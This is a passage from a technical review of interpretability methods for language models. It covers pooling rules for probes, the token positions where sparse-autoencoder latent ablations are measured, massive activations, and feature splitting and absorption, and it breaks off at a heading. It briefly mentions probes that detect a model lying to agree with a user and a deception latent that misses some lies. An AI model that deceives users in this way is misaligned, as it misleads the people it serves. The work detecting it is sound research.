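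For mean pooling, they averaged the activations and refitted the direction on the averages, so that they fitted and scored it on the same kind of input. The differences from the last token were much smaller. Truthfulness scores fell by between 0.007 and 0.016, and sentiment scores rose by between 0.006 and 0.015, although none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging doesn't lower sentiment scores because reviewers express sentiment throughout a review.

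In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report separately which tokens they use to fit probes and which they use to score them. They fit truthfulness probes in three ways: on the last token, on the average of all tokens, and on every token as its own example. They score every probe on the average, citing earlier work that found this best. A probe fitted on the last token is therefore never tested on the last token alone, a mismatch like the one in Sadeghi and Becker's max-pooling test, and this gives probes fitted on the average an advantage. Ying and colleagues chose the average for fitting too. Their comparison supports that choice when scoring averages, but it does not show that the last token holds less information about truth.

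### PoolBench

Agarwal built PoolBench to compare pooling rules while holding everything else fixed. It has 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets, labelled for 17 concepts such as academic tone, hedging, toxicity and planning. Most are 300–500 tokens long. For each concept, Agarwal trained logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, using about 700 positive and 700 negative passages, and measured AUROC by five-fold cross-validation.

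The 19 rules fall into five families. The first uses a single position, such as the first or last token. The second treats all tokens alike, for example by taking their mean or maximum. The third averages a window, such as the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The fourth weights tokens by attention or word frequency, or uses the ten attention heads that best predict the concept. The fifth selects tokens by grammar, for instance only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One grammatical rule never matched anything because of a parser fault and always fell back on the mean, so only 18 rules are distinct.

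| Pooling rule | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ten best attention heads | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.773 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| One random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
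| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The last token ranks third of 19 on Llama, 14th on Gemma and 12th on Mistral. Whether a researcher who tested only one of these models would conclude that the last token beats the mean depends on the model, since it does so on Llama but does worse than the mean on the other two. The differences in score are small, with only 0.011 separating second place from 14th on Gemma.

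The rules differ more on some concepts than the averages suggest. Almost every rule scores close to 1 on six concepts, and no rule works on five others. On the six of intermediate difficulty, which include toxicity and sentiment, the top rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for every concept and model. Its overall lead on Llama is only 0.003, so the last token must score higher than the top rule on other concepts, presumably the five where no rule works.

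The scores for those five concepts are not random. The average AUROC for causation is 0.389, and with 1,400 passages the standard error at chance is about 0.015, so the probes rank passages in the wrong order more often than chance would explain. Agarwal attributes the failure to the models' representations, but the cross-validation split is another possible cause. For these concepts, each negative passage is a light rewrite of a positive one. If one of the pair was in the training set and the other in the test fold, the probe would have been trained on a near-copy of the test passage with the opposite label. Bajwa and Poesio kept such pairs in the same fold.

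Below-chance scores also distort the rankings. The first token, which scores at chance everywhere, has an average rank of 13.00 across concepts and models, slightly better than the last token's 13.12, because a chance score of 0.50 ranks above a below-chance score of 0.39. In Agarwal's significance test, 77 of 171 pairs of rules differ significantly, and the gap needed for significance is 8.07 rank positions. Only 15 pairs differ by that much in the published average ranks. The top rule, at 4.70, is significantly better than the last token by this threshold, but the plain mean, at 6.97, is not.

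Agarwal recommends the mean of four segment means as a general default. For steering, he recommends the plain mean or a length-normalised version of it, because these gave more consistent effects. The benchmark also compares four ways of constructing the direction and finds a gap of 0.147 between the best and the worst. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is larger, at 0.278, but the best rule is only 0.016 ahead of the last token. This suggests that a researcher who avoids the clearly bad pooling rules has little left to gain on average.

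### Why different tasks favour different rules

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested last-token, mean and max pooling on single sentences from company reports and news. Their probes detect whether a sentence concerns environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. They pooled the activations before fitting, so each probe was fitted and scored on vectors pooled the same way. Last-token pooling gave the most accurate probe for the environmental topic (0.951), and max pooling gave the most accurate probes for the social (0.922) and governance (0.864) topics.

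Max pooling can therefore perform best when the probe is fitted for it, but the evidence is weaker than the two-to-one result suggests. Each topic's score is the best of 12 combinations of model and pooling rule, and the confidence intervals extend 0.010 to 0.016 on either side. When Hazenoot and colleagues chose the pooling rule on validation sentences, the same model's governance score was only slightly lower, at 0.860 instead of 0.864. That score may still be somewhat too high, because the validation sentences are also among the 2,000 used to calculate it.

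Text length may explain part of the contrast with PoolBench, where max pooling scores 0.022 lower than mean pooling. A coordinate's maximum may well come from the relevant word in a 25-token sentence, but in a 400-token passage it is more likely to come from something unrelated.

The wording around a text also affects what a probe measures at the last token. Hazenoot and colleagues wrap each sentence in a statement that directs the model towards the concept, and they tried between two and nine wrappers per model and topic. The last token after such a prompt can hold something close to the model's answer to a question. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the last token is the end of a review or an answer, so "last token" refers to two rather different measurements.

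In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), probes that separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in tweets and Reddit comments do better with the last token than with the mean over tokens. With the mean-difference direction, both score about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers, but in deeper layers the last token generally scores higher, reaching about 0.8. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes context available early, whereas the last token needs several layers to collect it. In later layers, the average includes many tokens that carry little information about whether the question is rhetorical.

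On the tweets, averaging the last five or ten tokens, or only the tokens of the question, often worked as well as using the last token, and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On Reddit, averaging was less stable and often worse. The Reddit data has only 384 training examples, so some of the instability may be noise.

All of these probes were applied to text that the model did not write. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that the case is different for text that the model generates. They gave Qwen3-14B a caption, asked it to imagine the scene, and collected final-layer activations over 128 generated tokens. They then measured whether captions with similar activations belong to images that are similar according to a separate vision model, without fitting a probe. Their measure, debiased centred kernel alignment,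 is about 0 for unrelated sets and 1 for sets with identical similarity structures.

| Rule for the generated tokens | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

Averaging over the generated tokens clearly beats the best single token, even though Wang and colleagues picked that token using the same score they report. The gain disappears when they shuffle the pairing of captions and images, so averaging does not raise the score automatically. They conclude that different parts of the generation carry complementary information. Averaging over the prompt tokens brings no such gain and reaches only 0.184, because the representations of early prompt tokens contain no information from the rest of the caption.

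Using the last token, a default that works for prompts, can fail badly on generated text. Generation here stops at 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, so there is no particular reason to expect the last token to summarise the text. In a retrieval test, the ten nearest neighbours by last generated token shared 2.9 per cent of their members with the ten nearest images, against 12.1 per cent for the mean. For the caption's own tokens the results were close, at 6.2 per cent for the last token and 7.8 per cent for the mean.

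### Tuning the layer before the pooling rule

Researchers often save time by tuning one choice at a time. Suppose that a probe has these invented AUROCs:

| | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A researcher who starts with the mean will pick layer 12, compare the two rules there and conclude that the mean is better. One who starts with the last token will pick layer 24 and conclude that the last token is better. Both have tested each layer and each rule, but not every combination, and both find their starting choice confirmed. Only by comparing all four combinations can the first researcher see that their setting falls 0.03 short of the best one.

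Token position and layer interact in published results. In the study of rhetorical questions, how the mean compares with the last token depends on the layer. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens match the images best at intermediate layers and generated tokens at late ones, so a layer chosen using prompt tokens would put generated tokens at a disadvantage.

Agarwal chose each model's layer from three candidates by the average score of mean pooling, then compared all the rules at that layer. Using a simple baseline avoids picking the layer that most benefits the winning rule, but it still favours rules that resemble the mean, including the winner. Agarwal defends this procedure with rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990 between layers. But they are calculated over all combinations of concept and rule, and scores differ far more between concepts than between rules. Planning averages 0.959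 and causation 0.389 at any reasonable layer, so the correlation would be high even if the ranking of rules within every concept changed between layers. Correlating the rules separately for each concept would be a better test.

Ying and colleagues fixed the scoring rule before they tuned the layer, the kind of probe and the way of fitting it. They used activations from every fifth layer of an 80-layer model, three kinds of probe and three ways of fitting, which gave about 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, all scored on the average token. They selected layer 33, logistic regression and fitting on the average, based on how well probes transferred among five kinds of truth, such as empirical and ethical. Trying two more scoring rules would have tripled the number of combinations and could have changed the best layer.

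Their main finding is that probes fitted on these kinds of truth fail almost completely when the model lies to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). The fixed scoring rule does not account for all of this failure, because a probe trained on all the datasets together, at the same layer and with the same pooling, detects these lies well, so the information is available in the average token. It is still unknown whether probes fitted on ordinary truths would transfer better with another rule.

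### Bugs that look like position effects

A fault in the code can affect one pooling rule but not another, as PoolBench shows. It defines two of its rules, "first token" and "CLS", by the same formula, the activation at the first position, yet "first token" scores 0.502 and "CLS" scores 0.663. The first position holds the same marker for every text, and nothing precedes it, so the expected score is 0.50 and the "CLS" rule must be using something other than that activation.

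The winning rule raises a similar doubt. It cuts a passage into four segments, averages each and averages the four results. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, this equals the plain mean. Otherwise the last segment is up to three tokens shorter, and in a passage of 300 tokens or more, each of its tokens gets at most about 4 per cent more weight than the others. That difference seems too small to add 0.010 to the average AUROC. Two concepts, toxicity and deference, use much shorter texts, whose segments can be quite unequal. If the whole lead came from those two, each would have to gain about 0.08. If they do not account for the lead, the code probably does something that the formula omits.

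Low-precision arithmetic can do more damage. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a coordinate equals 1.0 at each of 400 tokens and a program adds the values one by one in this format. The sum stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256, giving a mean of 256/400 = 0.64. If the coordinate equals 0.9 at every token, the sum also stops at 256 and the mean is again 0.64, so a probe that relies on this coordinate cannot distinguish the two passages.

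Mean pooling can introduce rounding error when it sums activations at low precision. Last-token pooling avoids this error because it doesn't involve a sum. A researcher who sees mean pooling perform near chance and last-token pooling work well might conclude that the model gathers the property at the end of the text. Software libraries often keep the running sum in 32 bits, which prevents the problem, but a hand-written loop may not. Recomputing a few averages at higher precision takes seconds and would reveal the error.

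### What a good score at one position shows

A high score at a token shows that a probe can read the property there, but the model may have computed it at an earlier token and copied it forward by attention. The model may also represent the property at many tokens at once. In PoolBench, a single random token gives an AUROC of 0.9998 for academic tone in Llama, so the last token's 0.997 is not evidence that the property is concentrated at the end of the passage.

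As with layers, the model may not use the property at the position where a probe reads it. In PoolBench, pooling over the best attention heads ranks second for detection, but steering with the resulting direction has an effect near or below zero on Llama and Gemma. Ying and colleagues found a direction that detects truth across all their datasets, but steering along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Yao and colleagues did get a model to produce more rhetorical questions by adding their last-token direction, with ratings of about 7 out of 10 at the strongest setting. The position where a researcher ablates a latent is a separate choice from the position where a probe reads it.

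## The token at which a latent's effect is measured

An SAE latent can be active at hundreds of tokens in the evaluation text, so researchers must choose the tokens at which to ablate it. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, argues that papers rarely report this choice and that the usual rule makes it depend on the dictionary under study.

### Switching off a latent at one token

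Let h be the residual-stream vector at some token, a the latent's activation there and d its decoder direction. Noël replaces h with

h′ = h − a·d,

runs the remaining layers, and takes as the effect the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution and the altered one.

According to Noël, researchers usually measure at the token where the latent fires hardest, that is, where a is largest. The habit comes from neuroscience, where researchers characterise a neuron by whatever excites it most. But a is an output of the SAE's encoder, so two dictionaries can lead to different tokens. Suppose that two SAEs both have a latent for giving, with these invented values:

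| Token | Activation in SAE A | Activation in SAE B | Effect of removing the latent, in either SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| handed | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| gave | 8.9 | 9.0 | 0.20 |

Following the rule, the researcher would measure the latent's effect at "handed" for SAE A and at "gave" for SAE B. They would report effects of 0.05 and 0.20 and conclude that the latent matters four times as much in B, although its effect is the same in both SAEs at each token.

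### How often two dictionaries lead to the same token

Noël first tested this on six of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which cover three widths and two levels of sparsity. For each of the 15 pairs of dictionaries, Noël matched latents whose decoder directions were each other's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then checked whether both latents in a match activated most strongly at the same token. Depending on the pair, 30 to 48 per cent of the matched latents did.

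Agreement rises with the similarity of the decoder directions. In two pairs of dictionaries that Noël examined more closely, it was about 11 per cent for latents with a cosine between 0.50 and 0.60. For latents with a cosine above 0.90, it was 60 per cent in one pair and 52 per cent in the other. Even near-duplicates disagree, perhaps partly because the encoder determines where a latent fires, while the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

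Released dictionaries differ in several ways at once, and their latents have no common numbering. Noël therefore also trained six SAEs from the same random starting point, so that latent 500 begins as the same direction in each. One is a baseline, and each of the others changes a single setting:

- a learning rate ten times lower
- 41 active latents per token instead of 82
- a different order of the training text
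- decoder directions held at a cosine of 0.80 to their starting point
- decoder directions held at a cosine of 0.90 to their starting point

Noël repeated the whole design on Gemma 3 1B. With 384 evaluation sequences of 512 tokens, two of the six SAEs had the same strongest token for 13.9 per cent of latents on Gemma 2 2B and 11.3 per cent on Gemma 3 1B. The Gemma 2 2B figure is about four times the 3.5 per cent expected from picking at random among the tokens where each latent fires. Researchers who compare two published effects, however, assume agreement much closer to 100 per cent.

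Surprisingly, SAEs with a common starting point agree less than Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries do. Noël's matching procedure selects latents that are already similar, whereas latents that share a starting point may not stay similar. In the baseline SAE, the median cosine between a latent's initial and final directions was only 0.231, so some latents with the same number may have come to represent different concepts. Those latents would then be expected to fire at different tokens. Noël also trained each SAE on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope.

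### More text makes agreement worse

A larger sample usually makes a measurement more stable, but here it has the opposite effect.

| Evaluation sequences | Same strongest token, Gemma 2 2B | Same strongest token, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

A maximum depends on a single token. In the invented example, adding a sentence with "passed", which has an activation of 9.2 in A and 8.9 in B, would move A's measurement to this third token and leave B's at "gave". With more text, more tokens have activations close to the maximum, and small differences between encoders then determine which one has the highest activation. An average over many tokens would avoid this problem because each new token changes it only slightly.

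### Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens

To find out how much the choice of token distorts a comparison, Noël split the variance of the measured effects into components. The important one is the latent-by-dictionary interaction. Suppose latents P and Q have effects of 0.4 and 0.2 in one dictionary and 0.3 and 0.1 in another. Both effects are lower in the second dictionary, but the difference between them is the same, so there is no interaction. If the effects in the second dictionary were 0.2 and 0.4 instead, the ranking would reverse, and all the variance would be interaction. A reader would normally conclude that which latents matter depends on the dictionary.

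Noël measured each latent at six tokens per dictionary and chose those tokens in two ways. In the first design, Noël chose the six tokens separately for each dictionary, taking those where its own version of the latent was most active. In the second, Noël used the same six tokens for all dictionaries, choosing those where the latent's lowest activation across the dictionaries was highest, so that the latent was active in every dictionary at each token.

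| Model | Latents | Tokens | Interaction, share of variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | each dictionary's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | each dictionary's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The generalizability coefficient in the last column estimates how well a ranking of latents would hold up with a different set of dictionaries. Noël defines it as

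Eρ² = v(latent) / (v(latent) + v(interaction) + v(residual)/n),

where each v is a variance component and n is the number of dictionaries. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking carries over perfectly. As Noël points out, the coefficient rises largely because the interaction is in its denominator, so the rise is not separate evidence.

Noël concludes that most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries comes from measuring at different tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël measured only at each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Only 49 of 5,436 combinations of latent and token were common to all six SAEs, too few to separate the two explanations, so Noël measured again at shared tokens and then withdrew the earlier conclusion.

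The estimator may partly explain the fall to zero. Noël estimates the interaction from how much the dictionaries' average effects differ, after subtracting the difference that the spread across tokens would produce by chance. This is correct when each dictionary uses its own tokens. When the tokens are shared, an unusual token shifts every dictionary's average by the same amount and adds no difference between them, so its share of the spread should not be subtracted. Noël's formula has no term for shared tokens. If Noël used it for both designs, the estimate for shared tokens is too low by a sixth of the variance that comes from tokens. If tokens accounted for 60 per cent of the variance and the true interaction were 8 per cent, the estimate would be 8 − 60/6 = −2 per cent, which Noël would report as 0. Noël does mention negative estimates at smaller corpus sizes, which would fit this explanation,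 but an unbiased estimator can also go negative when the true value is near zero. A simple check would be to correlate the dictionaries' average effects at the shared tokens.

The shared design also leaves out many latents. Noël started with 240 per model, but only 55 per cent on Gemma 2 2B and 35 per cent on Gemma 3 1B fired in all six SAEs at a common token. Requiring six such tokens reduced the numbers to 93 and 53. Both rows for each model use the same latents, so this filter cannot by itself create the difference between the rows, but it does limit the finding to latents that fire fairly consistently. Over the full sample, measured at each dictionary's own tokens, the interaction was 18.4 and 24.8 per cent.

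Noël's rule for choosing shared tokens might also favour tokens on which the SAEs already agree. To test this, Noël pooled the top tokens of all six SAEs, kept those on which every SAE was active, and ranked them by average activation. The interaction stayed at 0.0 per cent on Gemma 2 2B but rose from 2.4 to 6.3 per cent on Gemma 3 1B, where only 36 latents remained. The gain in the coefficient on that model was no longer distinguishable from zero.

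The evidence is therefore strong that different dictionaries lead to measuring effects at different tokens, but weaker on how much of their disagreement goes away when the tokens are the same. Both models come from the Gemma family. Noël also reports withdrawing five claims during the project and warns that every mechanism that had looked convincing with 96 sequences failed with 384.

### Why one token cannot stand for a latent

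The results above supersede an analysis of 96 sequences in the earlier version. In that analysis, 67.4 per cent of the variance lay between different tokens for the same latent and dictionary. This figure is probably inexact, but it suggests that the token matters more than the dictionary. Noël could not predict which tokens give large effects. The token's position in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank among the latent's activations together explained only 0.5 per cent of the variance between tokens.

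The content of the surrounding text may explain more of the variation in a latent's effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They used three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same direction from the reconstruction, but later layers combine that change with other activations, which differ between contexts. They found that few latents change the logits in one consistent direction.

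The changes vary most for latents that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, a string of random words appears a second time, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. A latent that helps with copying might raise the model's score for "enlarged" in one prompt and for another word in the next, so its effects have no direction in common. Such latents can still be important. In a task where the model must learn labels for groups of words, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents at each token, cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Latents tied to stored facts, such as a city's country, had more regular effects, although these usually spanned several directions.

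### Dividing by the size of the intervention

Removing a latent with a large activation changes the residual stream more than removing one with a small activation. Noël found that the median size of the change, ‖a·d‖, was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. The raw KL divergence therefore depends on both the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to its direction.

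Noël compared 40 of the rarest latents in a trained dictionary with 35 latents of matching frequency in an untrained, random one. He used the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which here is the median ratio of a trained latent's effect to a random latent's effect across all pairs. With raw KL, the ratio was 0.683 (95 per cent interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained latents seemed to matter less than the random ones. When each KL was divided by the size of its intervention, the ratio was 1.687 (1.171 to 2.498), so the trained latents seemed to matter more. The latents and the model were the same, and both intervals exclude 1.

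Noël recommends dividing KL by the size of the intervention, but this changes what is measured. Raw KL measures how much the prediction depends on the latent at its actual strength, while KL per unit of size comes closer to measuring how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. Dividing does not entirely remove the influence of size, because KL grows roughly with the square of the size for small interventions. Doubling the size therefore roughly quadruples KL and doubles the divided value. Dividing by the squared size would also be defensible, at least for small interventions. If a paper reports both the raw effect and the size of the intervention, readers can calculate any of these measures.

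### The first token and other special tokens

Many models receive a special marker at the start of every text. Its activation is often enormous compared with those of ordinary tokens, which can ruin an average. The usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the mean activation. For one released Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël obtained 0.863 without the first token and −3.5 with it.

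A single token can make the explained variance negative if its squared error is large enough. Suppose 500 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.14. The explained variance is then 0.86. Adding one token with a squared distance of 1,000 and a squared error of 6,700 lowers it to 1 − 6,770/1,500 = −3.5.

The SAE reconstructs this token badly because Gemma Scope excludes start, end and padding tokens, so its SAEs were never meant to reconstruct them, as Delisle and Tan (2026) note in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They reproduced the problem in GPT-2 by training SAEs without the extremely large activations and then scoring them on all tokens. The explained variance was −2.5, compared with 0.996 for SAEs trained on all activations.

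If the SAE was trained on such tokens, including them inflates the score instead. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component, which the huge activations dominate. Outside that component, the SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance unexplained.

Dropping the first token does not always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance lies along this one direction with different tokens left out:

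| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without any special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Qwen, ordinary tokens also have huge activations, so a researcher would have to filter by size.

The same activations can distort a ranking of latents by importance. Delisle and Tan zeroed each latent across the evaluation text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match when they retrained the SAE from another random start. When they removed latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, 77.5 per cent of the new top 50 had a match. A few extreme tokens can determine which latents rank highest, even when effects are averaged over all tokens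 rather than taken from a single maximum.

### What five papers report about their measurements

Noël checked whether five papers that switch off single latents state the token position at which they measured the effect, and whether they allow for the size of the intervention. The papers are Bricken and colleagues (2023), Marks and colleagues (2024), Templeton and colleagues (2024), Gao and colleagues (2024), and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*). AI agents read the papers, and Noël confirmed the methods against the originals. Noël found a stated position only in Templeton and colleagues, who used one hand-picked token, and found no paper that divides effects by intervention size.

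The audit can show only what papers report, and Noël acknowledges that researchers may have applied a control without mentioning it. It also cannot establish how common the hardest-firing rule is, because the only work Noël names as using it is the earlier draft of the same paper. At least one of the blank entries is wrong, because Cho and colleagues do state their rule. They average a latent's effect over every token where it is active and exclude latents with fewer than five such tokens. They do not divide by intervention size, but they compare each latent with randomly chosen ones whose average activation is within a factor of two.

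Noël recommends that papers do four things:

1. State the token rule and how many tokens they used per latent.
2. Give the effect per unit of intervention size.
3. Drop special tokens before averaging and check that the explained variance is plausible.
4. Repeat the comparison with several defensible ways of training the SAE and report the range.

The last item affects the result in Noël's data. The baseline SAE's latents had 1.114 times the effect of those in the SAE held at a cosine of 0.80 to its starting point, with an interval that includes 1. They had 1.356 times the effect of those in the SAE held at 0.90. A researcher who trained only one of the two comparison SAEs could have reported no clear advantage using the SAE held at 0.80, or a substantial one using the SAE held at 0.90.

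### Layer depth and SAE family

Cho and colleagues studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". They removed each latent and recorded the change in the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed random latents.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last, but latents in early layers did more damage to later layers' representations. Noël's measurements fit this pattern. Three tokens after the intervention, the KL divergence was 38 per cent of its value at the altered token for layer 5 and 2 per cent for layer 24. After layer 24 of 26, almost no attention layers remain to carry a change to later tokens. A researcher who reads the output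 only at the altered token will therefore miss more of an early latent's effect than of a late one's.

The average change does not grow with depth in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, it was largest at layer 1 (−1.828) and only −0.108 at layer 30.

Cho and colleagues also conclude that a latent's causal role depends on the SAE family. After removing a latent, they checked whether its word stayed within twice the word's original rank at that layer. This happened for 96 to 98 per cent of Llama Scope latents and for 62 to 71 per cent of Gemma Scope latents in the two Gemma 2 models, so they call the Llama Scope latents redundant. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAE families. The Llama Scope latents also look far more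 important than the Gemma Scope latents when the effect is measured by the fall in the word's final logit, which had a median of 0.37 for Llama Scope on Llama and 0.002 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B.

Their comparisons within the same model are more informative. They matched 627 latents for the same words in Gemma Scope and in BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. Removing the BatchTopK latents lowered the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. Such gaps may arise partly because the matched latents fire at different tokens. For example, a latent for "al" changed the logit by −0.38 in Gemma Scope and by −2.72 in BatchTopK. Its automatic description is "the word et" in Gemma Scope but mentions the abbreviation "et al." in BatchTopK, so the two may not fire at the same tokens. Intervention size may also differ between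 families, which Cho and colleagues suggest is why Gemma Scope latents do less damage than those of another SAE with the same activation function.

Noël reimplemented Cho and colleagues' method of finding single-word latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found only 41 to 44 per cent as many as they report, but could not explain why. Cho and colleagues' own counts for that layer differ between two tables, 158 and 129, but this difference is too small to account for the shortfall. A mix-up between two detectors might be part of the reason. Cho and colleagues classify 0.47 per cent of this model's latents as single-word when they use activations, and 0.96 per cent at layer 12 when they compare decoder directions with word embeddings. Noël mentions the size of the text corpus, which should affect only the activation method. If Noël compared a result from that method with the 0.96 per cent, it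 would be about half as large. The discrepancy concerns the number of such latents, and Noël found no grounds to dispute the relation between depth and effect.

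## Choosing the dictionary width

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has a feature for giving can look for an SAE latent that fires on sentences about giving. The answer can depend on how many latents the SAE has.

In a hypothetical example, three SAEs of different widths are applied to the same layer of the same model. The test set contains some sentences about giving, and 40 per cent of the rest are about selling or lending. Each latent has the same activation strength whenever it fires.

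| Width | Latents closest to giving | Best AUROC of one latent | Above 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | one for any transfer, including selling and lending | 0.80 | No |
| 65,536 | one for giving | 1.00 | Yes |
| 262,144 | separate ones for presents, donations and handing things over, each covering a third of the giving sentences | 0.67 | No |

Researchers who used only the narrowest or the widest SAE would report that the model has no feature for giving, although the model's activations are the same in all three rows. They could get a perfect score with the widest SAE by combining three latents, but only if they knew which three.

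### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described this kind of division, called feature splitting, in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of the original examples. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain characters. A larger SAE had three, which fired separately on letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

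The training loss favours splitting because one specific latent adds less to the sparsity penalty than two general ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine, one per combination, needs only one. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) rather than the number of active latents, but the result is similar. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using two latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum gives √2 ≈ 1.41 for the same reconstruction. So a wide SAE may have a "blue square" latent even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

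According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), with an L1 penalty and enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, so making the dictionary wider does not remove the need to choose a width.

A researcher who looked at only one of the SAEs might conclude that the model treats all base64 text alike (from the small one) or that it has no general representation of base64 (from the large one). Neither conclusion follows, and the number of latents is not a count of the model's concepts.

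Splitting can be harmless when the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, one for tokens starting with "l" and one for tokens starting with "L". They detect such splits by adding latents to a probe one at a time and checking whether its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by more than 0.03.

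### Feature absorption

The same paper describes a more troublesome form of splitting. In an SAE of the same width at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

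Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter. Its cosine similarity with the probe's "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

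They call this *feature absorption* and trace it to the sparsity penalty. In a toy model with four features, feature 0 is active 25 per cent of the time. Feature 1 is active 5 per cent of the time and only together with feature 0, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". With one latent per feature, these two features need 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents on average. The SAE can instead make latent 1 stand for both features and switch latent 0 off whenever latent 1 is on. The reconstruction stays perfect, but the average number of active latents falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

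The toy SAE showed absorption even though it had exactly as many latents as there were features, so the right width does not prevent absorption. In real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increases with width, presumably because a wider dictionary has more room for latents tied to single words. It also increases as L0 falls.

A researcher who looks at the texts on which latent 6510 fires would see only words that start with S, and might conclude that it reliably detects that first letter. Because the latent does not fire on "short", they might then conclude that the model does not represent that word's first letter. The same mistake would matter more with a latent for deception that does not fire on some kinds of lie.

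Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, but the rates they report depend on several cut-offs they chose by inspecting the data. They count a case only if every "starts with S" latent is inactive and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They expect this rule to underestimate the true rate. Their method stops working after layer 17 because attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

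### Feature hedging

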